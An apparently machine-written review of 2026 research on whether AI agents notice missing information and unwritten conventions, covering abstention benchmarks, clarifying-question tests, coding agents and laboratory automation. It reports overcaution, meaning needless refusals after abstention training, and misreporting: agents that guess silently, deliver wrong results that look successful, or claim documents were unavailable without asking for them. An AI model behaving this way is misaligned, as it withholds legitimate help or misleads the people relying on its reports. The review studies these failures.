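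The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence. One problem in *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a 36-minute phone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but doesn't give the earlier rate. Models often point this out within a few sentences, then assume a rate and calculate a price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noted a missing premise in its reasoning, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

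Li and Gu trained the model on this single problem for ten steps. The training moved it towards how it already behaved when told to abstain from unanswerable questions, without rewarding any particular answer. The table shows the results on 744 test questions.

| Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
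| Unchanged | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instructed to abstain when necessary | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate filled in produced no improvement. Training on the version without the rate also raised abstention on history and graduate-level science questions. One payphone problem is unlikely to have taught the model to find missing premises in those subjects, so it could evidently detect many of them already and lacked only the tendency to act on them.

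The training should help when a model notices a gap. It would help much less when the model doesn't notice a convention, because Li and Gu found that the training changed what the model did after detecting a missing premise but left its ability to detect one about the same.

### QuestBench and a reward for stopping early

To tell whether a model abstains because information is missing, researchers need to compare its responses to incomplete and complete versions of the same question. QuestBench, a test that Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang published in 2025, allows this comparison for school mathematics because each of its incomplete problems is an ordinary problem with one quantity removed. A model that always answers or always abstains will fail one problem in each pair.

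*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. The 83 people in the analysis could usually tell which questions were unanswerable, and spent about as long on those as on the others. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the people, although it had been told that information might be missing. The models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then continued.

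The researchers therefore designed a reward for stopping soon after that point. A language model reads the reasoning and finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If this is sentence *k* of *n*, the reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *a* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining counts as correct when the question is unanswerable. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. A model that notes the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains gets about 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, it gets about 0.92.

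Training four small models with this reward raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 percentage points on average in the main results, though the paper's abstract gives 14.7%. It also shortened the models' reasoning by 44% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by about three percentage points.

The paper's comparisons suggest that, contrary to its title, the efficiency reward was not the main cause of the improvement in abstention. A simpler reward, for correct responses only, also made models abstain more often. On AbstentionBench questions other than those with false premises or subjective answers, the three smallest models abstained 69% of the time before training, 77% after training with the efficiency reward and 85% after training with the simpler one. All the models trained on a set in which about 60% of questions were unanswerable, which probably explains most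 of the gain. The efficiency reward's clearer benefits were shorter reasoning and slightly better accuracy on AbstentionBench's answerable questions.

### Asking over several turns

An agent in a laboratory should do more than decline to answer, because it can often ask someone. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Harvard's Zitnik Lab and Google DeepMind, extended QuestBench's approach to problems with up to four missing facts. The model asks for one fact at a time, receives the answer and decides whether to ask again.

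Suppose a model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim. If the animal could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle, the model may need to know whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. Researchers can check whether the facts the model requested leave only one possible animal, separately from whether it named the right one. They need both checks because a model can guess correctly. In an older set of medical cases, one model gave the right answer 60–70% of the time from the incomplete information alone. Huang and colleagues prevented this by giving each problem several versions with different answers.

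Models were asked how many facts they needed to solve a set of logic problems. They almost always recognized when something was missing, classing only 0.6% of the incomplete problems as complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model chose exactly the right facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little.

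The models' reasoning shows that noticing missing information can help little if a model doesn't identify what is missing. In the logic problems, models that mentioned the relevant facts in their first turn were more likely to obtain everything they needed. Merely stating that information was missing made almost no difference after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Similarly, the man with the dry cake knew something was wrong with the recipe but didn't know to ask about the cup.

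Models could recover from an irrelevant first question if their second asked for a relevant fact. In those cases, 12 of the 14 models had success rates within five percentage points of their rates when the first question was relevant. The more common problem was that models stopped asking before they had enough information.

These problems differ from local conventions because the model could see all the rules and, in most of the tasks, a list of facts it could ask about. An outsider is often missing a rule, such as "here, RT means the rocking table", that nobody has put on a list. Huang and colleagues leave missing rules for future work. Asking a model how many facts it needs also suggests that some may be missing, and a laboratory protocol gives no such hint.

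### Gaps that the wording does not show

Many test questions look incomplete because of how researchers made them. For three of AbstentionBench's datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question, so the reader can't tell what the question refers to. A missing number is noticeable because the calculation can't be completed without it. A false premise is less obvious, but a model can detect it if it knows the relevant facts. *EARS* (2026) warns that altered questions like these may not reflect the system-specific constraints that make real requests unanswerable.

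The AbstentionBench questions most like a local convention are those whose answers have changed since the model was trained. Nothing in the wording of a question about who holds some office, for example, shows that the familiar answer is out of date. On these questions, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* lists recall of 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3. On the mathematics problems, the three had scored within six points of one another.

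Claude's score suggests that a model can learn to treat a familiar answer as uncertain even without a cue in the question. It can draw on the general knowledge that office-holders change and that its training ended some time ago. General knowledge of how laboratories use abbreviations could help in the same way with "RT".

#### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may also discover a gap only after it starts a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps added. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data, but it isn't told how short a quick stop is. Another task concerns "overcrowded" schools, a term the database does not define. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question concerns one of the gaps.

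Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5–39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, the best model solved only about a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so for 23%.

Many of these gaps were hard to see from the instructions alone. Claude asked about 61% of them when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could not. Similarly, the Dutch researchers who replicated published studies mostly discovered what the methods left out by trying to carry them out.

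No model asked about more than half of the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models can use general engineering practice to fill almost any gap in a program plausibly, whereas database tasks depend more on specialized details. This explanation fits the results for Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked about a much larger share of the gaps in the database tasks, but not those for the two GPT models, which asked about a somewhat larger share in the programming tasks. Where this explanation holds, familiarity hides gaps in whole tasks much as it did with single words in Wu and Xiao's experiment.

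#### Gaps in research methods

The closest test to the laboratory case uses descriptions of real research methods. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 gaps that people encountered while trying to implement published methods, mainly in machine learning. The gaps come from reproducibility reports and from questions that programmers posted alongside the papers' code. One description refers to "activated parameters" without making clear what the phrase covers, so a reader can't tell how large a comparison network to build. Someone had later resolved each gap, so the researchers could write each description both with and without the gap.

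GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of 13 models, judged 31% of the descriptions with a gap to be ready to implement. When it had to find the gap, it described the right one in 40.5% of cases, or 16.0% if it also had to classify the gap. Some of its misses may have been real gaps that nobody had recorded, but probably few, because a check found that 94.5% of the recorded gaps were the main and only gap in their description.

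The model's average success rate at requesting the missing information rose from 13.6% when it had only the description to 80.6% when the researchers told it what was missing. Miyake and Norman's novices, who struggled to form questions about difficult material, may also not have known what information they lacked.

Ma and colleagues also made 497 artificial gaps by altering one detail in a complete description. Twelve of the 13 models distinguished complete descriptions from incomplete ones better when the gaps were artificial. This supports the warning in *EARS* and suggests that scores on deliberately damaged questions overstate how well models would notice gaps that people leave by accident.

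In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code for 20 methods whose descriptions deliberately left out a detail. The code ran in 70% of cases but implemented the intended detail in only 30%, so at least eight of the 20 programs ran without it. These failures are silent, because a user would see a working program and no error message. When the missing detail was supplied, 95% of the programs ran and 90% were faithful to the method.

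A local convention could be harder to spot than most of these gaps, because when a method is unclear, a careful reader can at least see that two implementations would fit the description.

### Needless refusals and questions

Agents can also abstain or ask too often. Kirichenko and colleagues found little needless abstention among mid-2025 models, but training a model to abstain can cause a lot of it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions that they could answer from retrieved documents or from what they already knew. A small model trained with Trust-Align answered 22.7% of the answerable questions correctly, while its base model answered 49.1% correctly. The trained model was about as accurate as the base model on the questions it attempted, and much of the drop came from declining questions that other models answered correctly.

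Li and Gu's model lost far less, perhaps because its test questions were clearly either complete or incomplete. The choice of training problem also mattered, since two others that Li and Gu tried raised needless abstention to 6–7%.

Better detection of missing information doesn't necessarily prevent needless abstention. Liu and colleagues used their probes to interrupt a model's reasoning and prompt it to abstain, which raised abstention with little loss of accuracy in their own tests. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on another model, it abstained needlessly on 33.3% of answerable questions and was no better than the untrained model at abstaining when it should. With their own training method, the rate of needless abstention was 18.4%.

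Trinh and colleagues measured the precision of agents that can ask questions, meaning the share of their questions that concerned a real gap in the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54% on the database tasks and 26% on the programming tasks. Some of the other questions may have been reasonable, since the simulated colleague recognized only the gaps the researchers planted. Because every task contained several gaps, the test doesn't show how often an agent would interrupt someone over a task with no missing information.

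Training can make models less likely both to miss gaps in information and to ask irrelevant questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward for finding more of the gaps. After training, the model found more gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on either database or programming tasks alone also improved results on the other.

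Needless questions matter more when real gaps are rare. GPT-5.6-Sol rejected 34% of Ma and colleagues' complete descriptions, and correctly rejected 69% of those with a gap. Suppose an agent with the same error rates reads 1,000 laboratory instructions, 50 of which depend on an unwritten convention. It would query about 35 of those 50, but also about 323 of the 950 that need no explanation. About one query in ten would concern a real gap, and people who had to answer every query might soon stop reading them carefully.

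## Agents tested on conventions withheld from them

Researchers can test whether an agent depends on a convention by giving it the same task with and without that convention. If the agent fails only when the convention is withheld, it needed the convention, but its score doesn't show whether it noticed that something was missing. To find that out, researchers have to examine how the agent worked, such as its searches, its reasoning and any questions it asked. Several studies published in 2026 withheld conventions that agents needed, but only some of them examined how the agents worked.

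### Identical instructions, with and without the file

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled comparison. It uses fifteen data-processing tasks, such as auditing airline bookings or scoring the risk of contract clauses, each with its own short file of private conventions. The instructions were worded identically whether or not the agent had the file.

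In one task, the agent calculates what a product costs from the prices of its parts, some of which have parts of their own. The file sets a 12% overhead, which applies again at every level. It also assigns a cost of 0.00 to any part without a listed price and −1.00 to any part that contains itself. Another company could reasonably choose different rules, so an agent could not work these out from the instructions and data, however skilled it was.

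Tian and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each task in each condition. It passed 51 of 75 runs with the file (68.0%) and none of the 75 without it. Even with the file, it failed every run on three of the tasks, but it passed 85% of runs on the other twelve.

The researchers also gave the agent a plausible but wrong file for the costing task. It raised the overhead to 15% and changed the rules for missing prices and for parts that contain themselves. The agent failed all five runs, though it had passed all five with the correct file. The correct file therefore helped because of its rules, not just because it gave the agent a document to follow. Nothing in the wrong file would have made a reader suspicious, so an agent using it would probably have been more confident than one with no file.

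The score of 0% without the file was largely built into the tasks, since Tian and colleagues chose conventions that nobody could derive. It does not show that the agent overlooked the gap. The instructions referred to "the established in-house specification" and told the agent to apply common conventions if it found none. They included this fallback so that agents would submit an answer instead of abstaining. An agent that looked for the specification, saw that it was missing and followed the instructions would have failed just like one that never looked. The paper reports whether the agents' answers were right, but not whether any agent without the file mentioned that something was missing.

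An agent can also fail when the conventions are available. Qwen3.6-Plus passed only 17 of 75 runs with the conventions file. For two tasks it had failed in every run, Tian and colleagues put the conventions and the data directly into a conversation and asked the model to restate the conventions, then solve the task. It did both correctly in all 20 conversations. The earlier failures therefore probably came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output, although the pass rate alone would have suggested a lack of knowledge.

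### Code that ran and failed every test

Developers report that much of what an agent needs to know about a software project has never been written down. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "Some context simply is not in the code". In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent behaves in such projects, examining its reasoning as well as its score.

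The programming tasks in *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) come from 25 real projects built with 11 software frameworks. An agent solves a task only if its code passes every test, with an average of about nine tests per function. The agent tested was OpenHands, an open-source program for coding agents, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2. It could read every file in the project but solved only 19.1% of the tasks.

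Jiang and colleagues first checked whether the agent was failing to find the right code. They gave it the source code for everything the correct solution depended on, which raised its score by a relative 19.9%, to about 23%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarize what it learned about that code. Adding the summaries improved the score by only a relative 4.8%. Most failures therefore had a cause other than missing code, and the agent often did not know how to use the right code even when it had it.

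In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a retrieval engine, which finds relevant passages in a collection and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The engine converts each passage and question into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test because it broke two unwritten rules.

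One rule required passages to be inserted into a fixed template before they were converted to numbers, because the project did the same with every question and the two had to be comparable. The agent converted the passages without the template. The conversion service accepted them, and the only effect was that searches returned worse matches.

The other rule was that new code was supposed to add its function for calling the language model to a shared directory, where other parts of the project looked for it. The agent gave the function to the engine, which needed nothing else, but did not add it to the directory. When the other parts did not find it, they switched to a default model without reporting a problem and produced wrong results.

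Jiang and colleagues examined the record of the agent's work and found that the agent had never looked for information about either rule, and that its reasoning showed no sign of noticing a gap. They conclude that agents do not realize when they lack tacit knowledge. The record is good evidence that the agent failed to notice in this case, and better evidence than a test score could be. But Jiang and colleagues do not report how many other failures they examined this way or how many showed the same pattern, so the study does not establish how often agents fail to notice.

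They also overstate how hidden the rules were when they write that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds. No document stated the rules, but the code that handled questions used the template, and other parts of the project used the shared directory. A programmer could have inferred both rules from those files. The agent had access to the same files but no particular reason to compare them with its own code.

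#### Searches that report success

An online service's conventions can be even harder to discover, because an agent can't read its code. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four queries to a service that filters by job seniority and company size. The service expected the abbreviation "vp" and a comma in the size range.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
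| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service reported success for all four queries. An agent that wrote "vice_president" could reasonably conclude that no such people were on record. When the company-size range contained a hyphen, the service returned exactly as many results as it did with no range, so it had evidently ignored the range. An agent that ran only that query would have seen a large, ordinary-looking set of results, and would have had no obvious reason to discover the problem by running the query again without the range.

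### Practice and unprompted delivery

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent make mistakes on code whose correct behaviour is already known, and then give it the lessons without waiting for it to ask. Their system, PRAXIS, works in four steps:

1. It removes the body of an existing function and has the agent rewrite it from a description. It then runs the original and the rewritten function on the same inputs and reports any differences to the agent, which can revise its code up to three times. If differences remain, the agent sees the original.
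2. It turns what the agent learned into short notes. Each note contains a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score.
3. It attaches each note to the function it came from, and copies it to connected functions where it seems relevant. Functions are connected if one calls the other or uses its data.
4. When the agent later searches for, opens or edits a function, PRAXIS adds that function's notes to what the agent sees, leaving out those with low confidence.

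The practice functions did not overlap with the test functions. During practice, the agent can see the difference between what its code did and what it should have done, which was missing in the case of the retrieval engine. The original function gives the agent a result to measure its own against, much as the published Q values did for the Glasgow physicists. Help then arrives automatically, so the agent doesn't have to suspect a gap before receiving it.

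PRAXIS solved 32.1% of the tasks, and the best competing method, another coding agent called OpenCollab, solved 27.5%. Jiang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 16.7%. Their percentages imply 131 tasks in total, of which PRAXIS solved 42 and OpenCollab 36. OpenHands, the same agent without PRAXIS, solved only 25.

When Jiang and colleagues took the rules directly from the source code instead of from practice, the score fell to 27.5%. When they kept the notes but retrieved them by text similarity instead of delivering them as the agent touched the code, it fell to 28.2%. Both the source of the rules and the way they are delivered seem to matter, although each difference is only five or six tasks.

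The benefit varied a great deal between models:

| Agent program and model | Solved without PRAXIS | Solved with PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 gained the most because it has strong general abilities but was trained on little code from these domains. They did not test this explanation. Every combination still failed more than half of the tasks. Practice may not have uncovered all the relevant rules, and some failures may have been ordinary programming errors.

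Two engineers rated 75 of the notes an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness. About a third of the notes described rules of the project's own domain, such as how it calculates a reward, and most of the others described how to call parts of the code or how those parts handle errors. Jiang and colleagues also applied PRAXIS to fixing bugs in scientific software, and the share of bugs resolved rose from 27.2% to 31.2%.

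### A correction that the agents read but did not connect

Scientific papers also leave out steps, but an agent that repeats an analysis can at least compare its result with the published one. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way, and then thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*.

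Wang and colleagues looked for unstated steps in the Nature papers by processing each paper twice, with a different language model each time. Another agent reconciled the two records, and a human expert reviewed every remaining item. The researchers counted a paper as underspecified if an agent had to make at least one choice that the public materials did not settle. Eleven of the thirteen papers were underspecified. For example, one omitted the number of angular bins used to divide its data, and others omitted the settings of a statistical fit.

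Wang and colleagues caution that some of their listed items may come from text extraction errors or incomplete access to supplementary material. Several items are also disagreements between the two models about what a paper meant, which could come from a model misreading the paper rather than from an omission. The count is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that agents face many unsettled choices than for the claim that eleven papers left out something an astronomer would need.

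The study does not report how often agents restored missing steps correctly. Its detailed evidence comes from the paper on old stars. The agents reproduced that paper's main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements cluster towards the galactic centre, but not its numbers. The selection rule in the text gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The agents also failed to match the reported spread of the stars around the centre, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (8,800 light years). These mismatches showed that something was wrong, and the agents began working backwards to find it, but they could not tell which step was responsible.

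The researchers then listed three choices that the paper left open: which of three sets of stars to include, whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements. The agents ran all twelve combinations without using the published value as a target. Every run finished without an error, and the results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. One combination, which included the correction, gave about 2.70.

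The correction matters because astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, a tiny apparent shift in its position as the Earth moves around the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. A measured parallax of 0.125 puts a star 8 kiloparsecs away, but adding a correction of 0.02 reduces the distance to 6.9. The agents had read the correction in the paper, but they did not recognize that it belonged in the calculation of the spread until the twelve results showed how much difference it made.

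The missing piece was therefore in the paper, like the short thread in the Moscow diagram, but the agents did not know that it mattered at that point. Wang and colleagues think an experienced astronomer might have made the connection intuitively, which is plausible, but they did not test this by giving the paper to any astronomers.

Reaching 2.70 is weak evidence that the agents recovered the original method, because one of twelve results spread over this range could easily fall near the published value by chance. Wang and colleagues also conclude that matching a published number does not prove that an agent has reconstructed the reasoning behind it. They do not name the models they used, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to other models.

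### Simulations that were too short

In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) describe what their agent did not know when it simulated a material, and how they fixed the problem. MatClaw writes and runs simulation code from a description of the task. The material was a single layer of copper indium thiophosphate, in which each copper atom can sit in one of two positions. The material's electric polarization reverses when the atoms move from one position to the other.

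In one task, the agent had to train a fast model of the forces between atoms, using data from an existing model. It could stop when the average error on separate test data fell below 0.10 electronvolts per ångström. The agent simulated the material for one picosecond at each of several temperatures, trained the new model, measured an error of 0.082 and stopped. The model was supposed to describe how copper atoms change position, but a copper atom needs about ten picoseconds or more to do this, so none changed position in the simulations. The test data came from an even shorter simulation, so it left out this behaviour too.

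For a second attempt, Zhang and Yakobson required "at least 20 ps per temperature" and gave the agent a paper on training such a model for this material. Copper atoms now changed position often, which made the test harder. The error rose to 0.103, so the agent had to continue, and two more rounds of training reduced the error to 0.098. The more useful model scored slightly worse than the one trained on data in which no atom had moved across.

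The agent received the paper and the requirement together, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. The requirement accounts for the longer simulations, and the agent learned from the paper to discard physically unrealistic configurations.

Another task was to find the material's Curie temperature, above which it loses its spontaneous polarization. The agent, this time running GPT-5.4, reported 230 K with an uncertainty of 35 K. It calculated this from simulations in which its measure of polarization was larger at 350 K than at 300 K, although polarization should shrink as the material warms. Zhang and Yakobson attribute the increase to insufficient sampling, and write that an experienced researcher would have extended or redesigned the simulations.

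They then added one requirement, that the agent "verify convergence" with a trial simulation near the expected temperature before starting the main ones. In the trial, the agent saw the polarization reverse direction 46 times, concluded that its measure was unsuitable there and switched to one that ignored direction. It reported 261 K with an uncertainty of 10 K, and took eight steps instead of seventeen. A smaller uncertainty does not guarantee a more accurate answer. The agent also made only one attempt under each set of instructions, so some of the improvement could be luck.

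The 20-picosecond minimum gave the agent specific information about how long to simulate, whereas the request to verify convergence added no new information about the material. The agent evidently knew how to check convergence, since it did so competently when asked, but it had not seen a reason to. MatClaw is therefore one of the few cases in which the researchers can identify a sign of trouble that was available to the agent but that it did not act on. By contrast, it repeatedly diagnosed and fixed errors that stopped its code from running.

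Zhang and Yakobson call the knowledge their agent lacked tacit, and Jiang and colleagues use the same word for the unwritten rules of software projects. Collins would call nearly all of it relational, because someone who knew it could have put it into words. A single sentence corrected each of MatClaw's main errors, and PRAXIS delivers its lessons as written notes. On one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, a file of about 1,000 characters worked as well as one four times as long. These studies therefore provide little evidence about knowledge that is hard to write down. A sense of when a result looks unsettled may be closer to that kind of knowledge, though a short reminder was enough to prompt the check here.

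### Whether stronger agents search or ask

DeepSeek-V3.2, the main model in the PRAXIS study, is weaker than the best models of late 2026. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on questions about a made-up company's records. When the questions or the company's documents stated all the necessary rules, and the models could run code, Claude answered 25 of 27 questions correctly, GPT-6 Astra 24 and DeepSeek none. An unwritten rule may therefore not be the only reason DeepSeek fails a difficult task.

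Gruenbaum and colleagues then asked eight questions that depended on facts not stated in any question or document. In one, the sales system shows that a customer is owed no credit for service failures, but a salesperson promised one on a recorded call. An agent that trusts the sales system gives a wrong answer without meeting any obstacle. Each model made 48 attempts, half of them with the ability to run code. Claude was right in 33, GPT-6 Astra in 25 and DeepSeek in none. The strongest models can therefore often find unwritten facts if the records contain evidence of them.

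The agents did much worse when dates were the only evidence. One question asked which engineer had the most open work on the company's plans. The company had an old list of planned work and a current one, and only the dates of the last changes showed which list was in use. Another asked which of several renewal offers a customer had signed, when only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. Across all the models, one of 72 attempts at these two questions was correct.

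Claude and GPT-6 Astra also searched less on these two questions than on the other six, averaging 7 to 17 tool calls per attempt, compared with 17 to 109. Neither declined to answer them, although GPT-6 Astra declined in 10 of its attempts at other questions. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents probably found a plausible value in the record the question named, and stopped. The lack of further searching is better evidence of a failure to notice than the wrong answers are, but it is still indirect, because the researchers kept only counts of the agents' actions. They also did not test people on the same questions.

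Agents can notice that something is missing and still not ask for it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which several agents held separate private documents and could message one another. In legal tasks, they varied whether the instructions said which agent held a missing document. Agents mostly contacted the others when the instructions pointed to the gap. Otherwise they often wrote their report from what they had, even though they could look up the other agents in a directory.

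In some of these reports, the agent named a specific document and wrote that nobody had provided it, when another agent that it had never contacted had the document. The writer knew which document it lacked but did not ask for it. Similarly, van der Meij's students who reported uncertainty asked no more questions than others. A researcher who read only the finished report could not tell whether the document was really unavailable.

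Whether an agent asks may also depend on whether the gap hinders its work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) obscured or removed the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 computer tasks, and ran each version with five models and four agent programs. The share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear or missing, but by only 2 points when the restrictions were. However, unclear or missing restrictions reduced the share of runs that respected them by 73 points. This drop alone doesn't show that the agents were careless, because an agent can't reliably obey a rule it hasn't been told.

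The researchers estimated what would have happened if every run in which the agent asked for clarification had gone as well as a run with full instructions. Much of the unfinished work would have been completed, but most of the violations of restrictions would still have occurred, so the agent probably asked nothing in most of the runs that broke a restriction. An agent soon has to stop or ask if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish the job without knowing about a restriction. Most of the conventions in these studies were like the restrictions in this way.

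## Where language models lacked local knowledge in laboratory work

Agents in automated laboratories write instructions for robots and instruments, so they may lack knowledge about a machine or a liquid as well as about the meaning of a word. In the published cases, some developers described the laboratory to the agent beforehand, some scientists corrected the agent after something had gone wrong, and a few agents noticed a gap in their knowledge and asked.

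### Laboratories described in advance

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent for the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules and runs experiments on automated equipment. The agent turns a scientist's request in ordinary language into a protocol for the machines. In a simulated laboratory that mixes coloured liquids, the agent's first protocol was correct in 63 of 65 attempts (97%).

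Before each attempt, EOS gave the agent a description of every device in the laboratory and every task it could perform, including the permitted values. The agent could also submit a draft to a program that listed errors, such as a device that did not exist or a value outside its range. The high success rate is therefore good evidence that an agent can use local details that someone has written down, but weak evidence about how it handles unwritten ones.

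One of the two failures was a missing line of code. In the other, the protocol mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. The agent's description of the laboratory included that task, so this was a planning mistake rather than a missing convention.

A more demanding test used a description of a real robotic chemistry platform at the University of British Columbia. The researchers listed the platform's devices and tasks but withheld the code that runs them, and they kept each request to a sentence or two. The agent reproduced the order of steps in the two shorter processes. In the longest one, which purifies a compound by crystallization, its first attempt differed from the platform's own program in two ways. It tried to improve only the yield, while the program is also designed to improve purity and remove impurities, and it treated the shaking speed as a variable, which the program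 keeps constant.

The researchers then gave the agent a tool for asking the scientist questions. This time it noticed that the request had not specified what to optimize, and asked. In several trials it also pointed out that the calibration was slow, and asked whether to separate it from the rest to avoid repeating it. Nobody had mentioned this problem to the agent, so it had evidently thought about how the protocol would work in practice.

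Angelopoulos and colleagues do not report that the agent asked about the shaking speed. As with the restrictions in *AM-Bench*, the agent could get the speed wrong and still finish the job, and nothing in the request suggested that the laboratory keeps the speed constant.

The agent erred mainly by making assumptions instead of asking, although it could use the question tool at any time. When it wrote a protocol for weighing a vial, for example, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. The checking program could not catch this assumption because the protocol was valid in form. Angelopoulos and colleagues nevertheless counted all ten weighing protocols as correct, so a protocol counted as correct could still contain something that a member of the laboratory might have changed.

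#### Notes attached to the equipment

Agents like this one depend on descriptions that someone has to write. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, puts them in each device's driver, the software a computer uses to operate the device. Every driver offers the same basic commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. It also holds plain-language notes about things the device's code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. Anthropic writes that people have mostly kept this information in paper manuals, on their own computers or as tacit knowledge.

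Users can write the notes themselves or let an agent interview them. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. According to Anthropic, the file gives an agent everything it needs to know to operate the device.

This can be true only if the user knows what to include. Someone who remembers the weight of a robot arm can write it down, because they know it matters. The laser builders mounted the capacitor close to the electrode without knowing why, so they probably would not have mentioned its position. A description of each device may also leave out how a particular sample behaves inside it, which caused trouble in one of the standard's first trials.

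### An error with a physical cause

The biotechnology company Genentech tried the standard on a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. Anthropic's model Claude coordinated a liquid-handling robot, a robot arm and an instrument that reads the samples. Some samples foamed, which caused errors. Anthropic reports that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognize the errors as physical failures and not software bugs.

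noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technology company's summary of the trials, gives more detail. Claude's first response was to try again in the same place with different settings, which stirred up more foam. It had recovered without help from other errors, such as failing to pick up a pipette tip. After the researchers explained the cause, Claude took it into account for the rest of the run, and the lesson was saved for later work.

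The equipment reported errors, so Claude almost certainly knew something was wrong, but it looked for the cause in the wrong place. Stirring makes protein solutions foam in any laboratory, so the knowledge it needed was not particularly local, and Claude had probably read about this in training. It did not connect that fact with the errors. A technician standing beside the robot could have seen the foam.

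Better observation may make some of these explanations unnecessary. In another trial, at the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. According to noze, the system searched for connected equipment that could help and messaged the staff with a proposed remedy. The two trials used different equipment for different tasks, so they can't show how much the camera contributed. But they suggest that an agent that can see what a person sees can gain some of the knowledge that seems to depend on the person's experience.

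### Recovering a laser by experiment

QuEra, a quantum computing company, used the standard for a skill much closer to the ones Collins studied. Its computers control individual atoms with lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that restoring this frequency after a disturbance used to require a particular expert with an intuitive knowledge of the lasers, who sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. It adds that such lasers have depended for more than twenty years on know-how that students passed on to one another.

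The laser can also stabilize at a wrong frequency. An agent that checked only for stability would mistakenly conclude that the laser had recovered. It needs a separate wavelength measurement to detect the error.

Claude worked on a real laser, trying ways to restore it, reading the instruments and revising its approach. It used what it learned to write a program that identifies a disturbance from the instrument readings and selects a response. The program reports success only if the laser is stable and its wavelength matches the target. In 700 trials, 100 for each of seven kinds of disturbance, the program restored the laser 695 times (99.3%) and correctly did not report success in the other five. It took seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for an expert.

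This figure measures the finished program, which runs without a language model. It shows that what Claude learned was useful, but not how an agent would respond to an unfamiliar problem while operating the laser.

People set the scope of the work, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof of a recovery. A laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. QuEra doesn't describe these ideas, but Claude evidently did not recognize by itself that they were mistaken.

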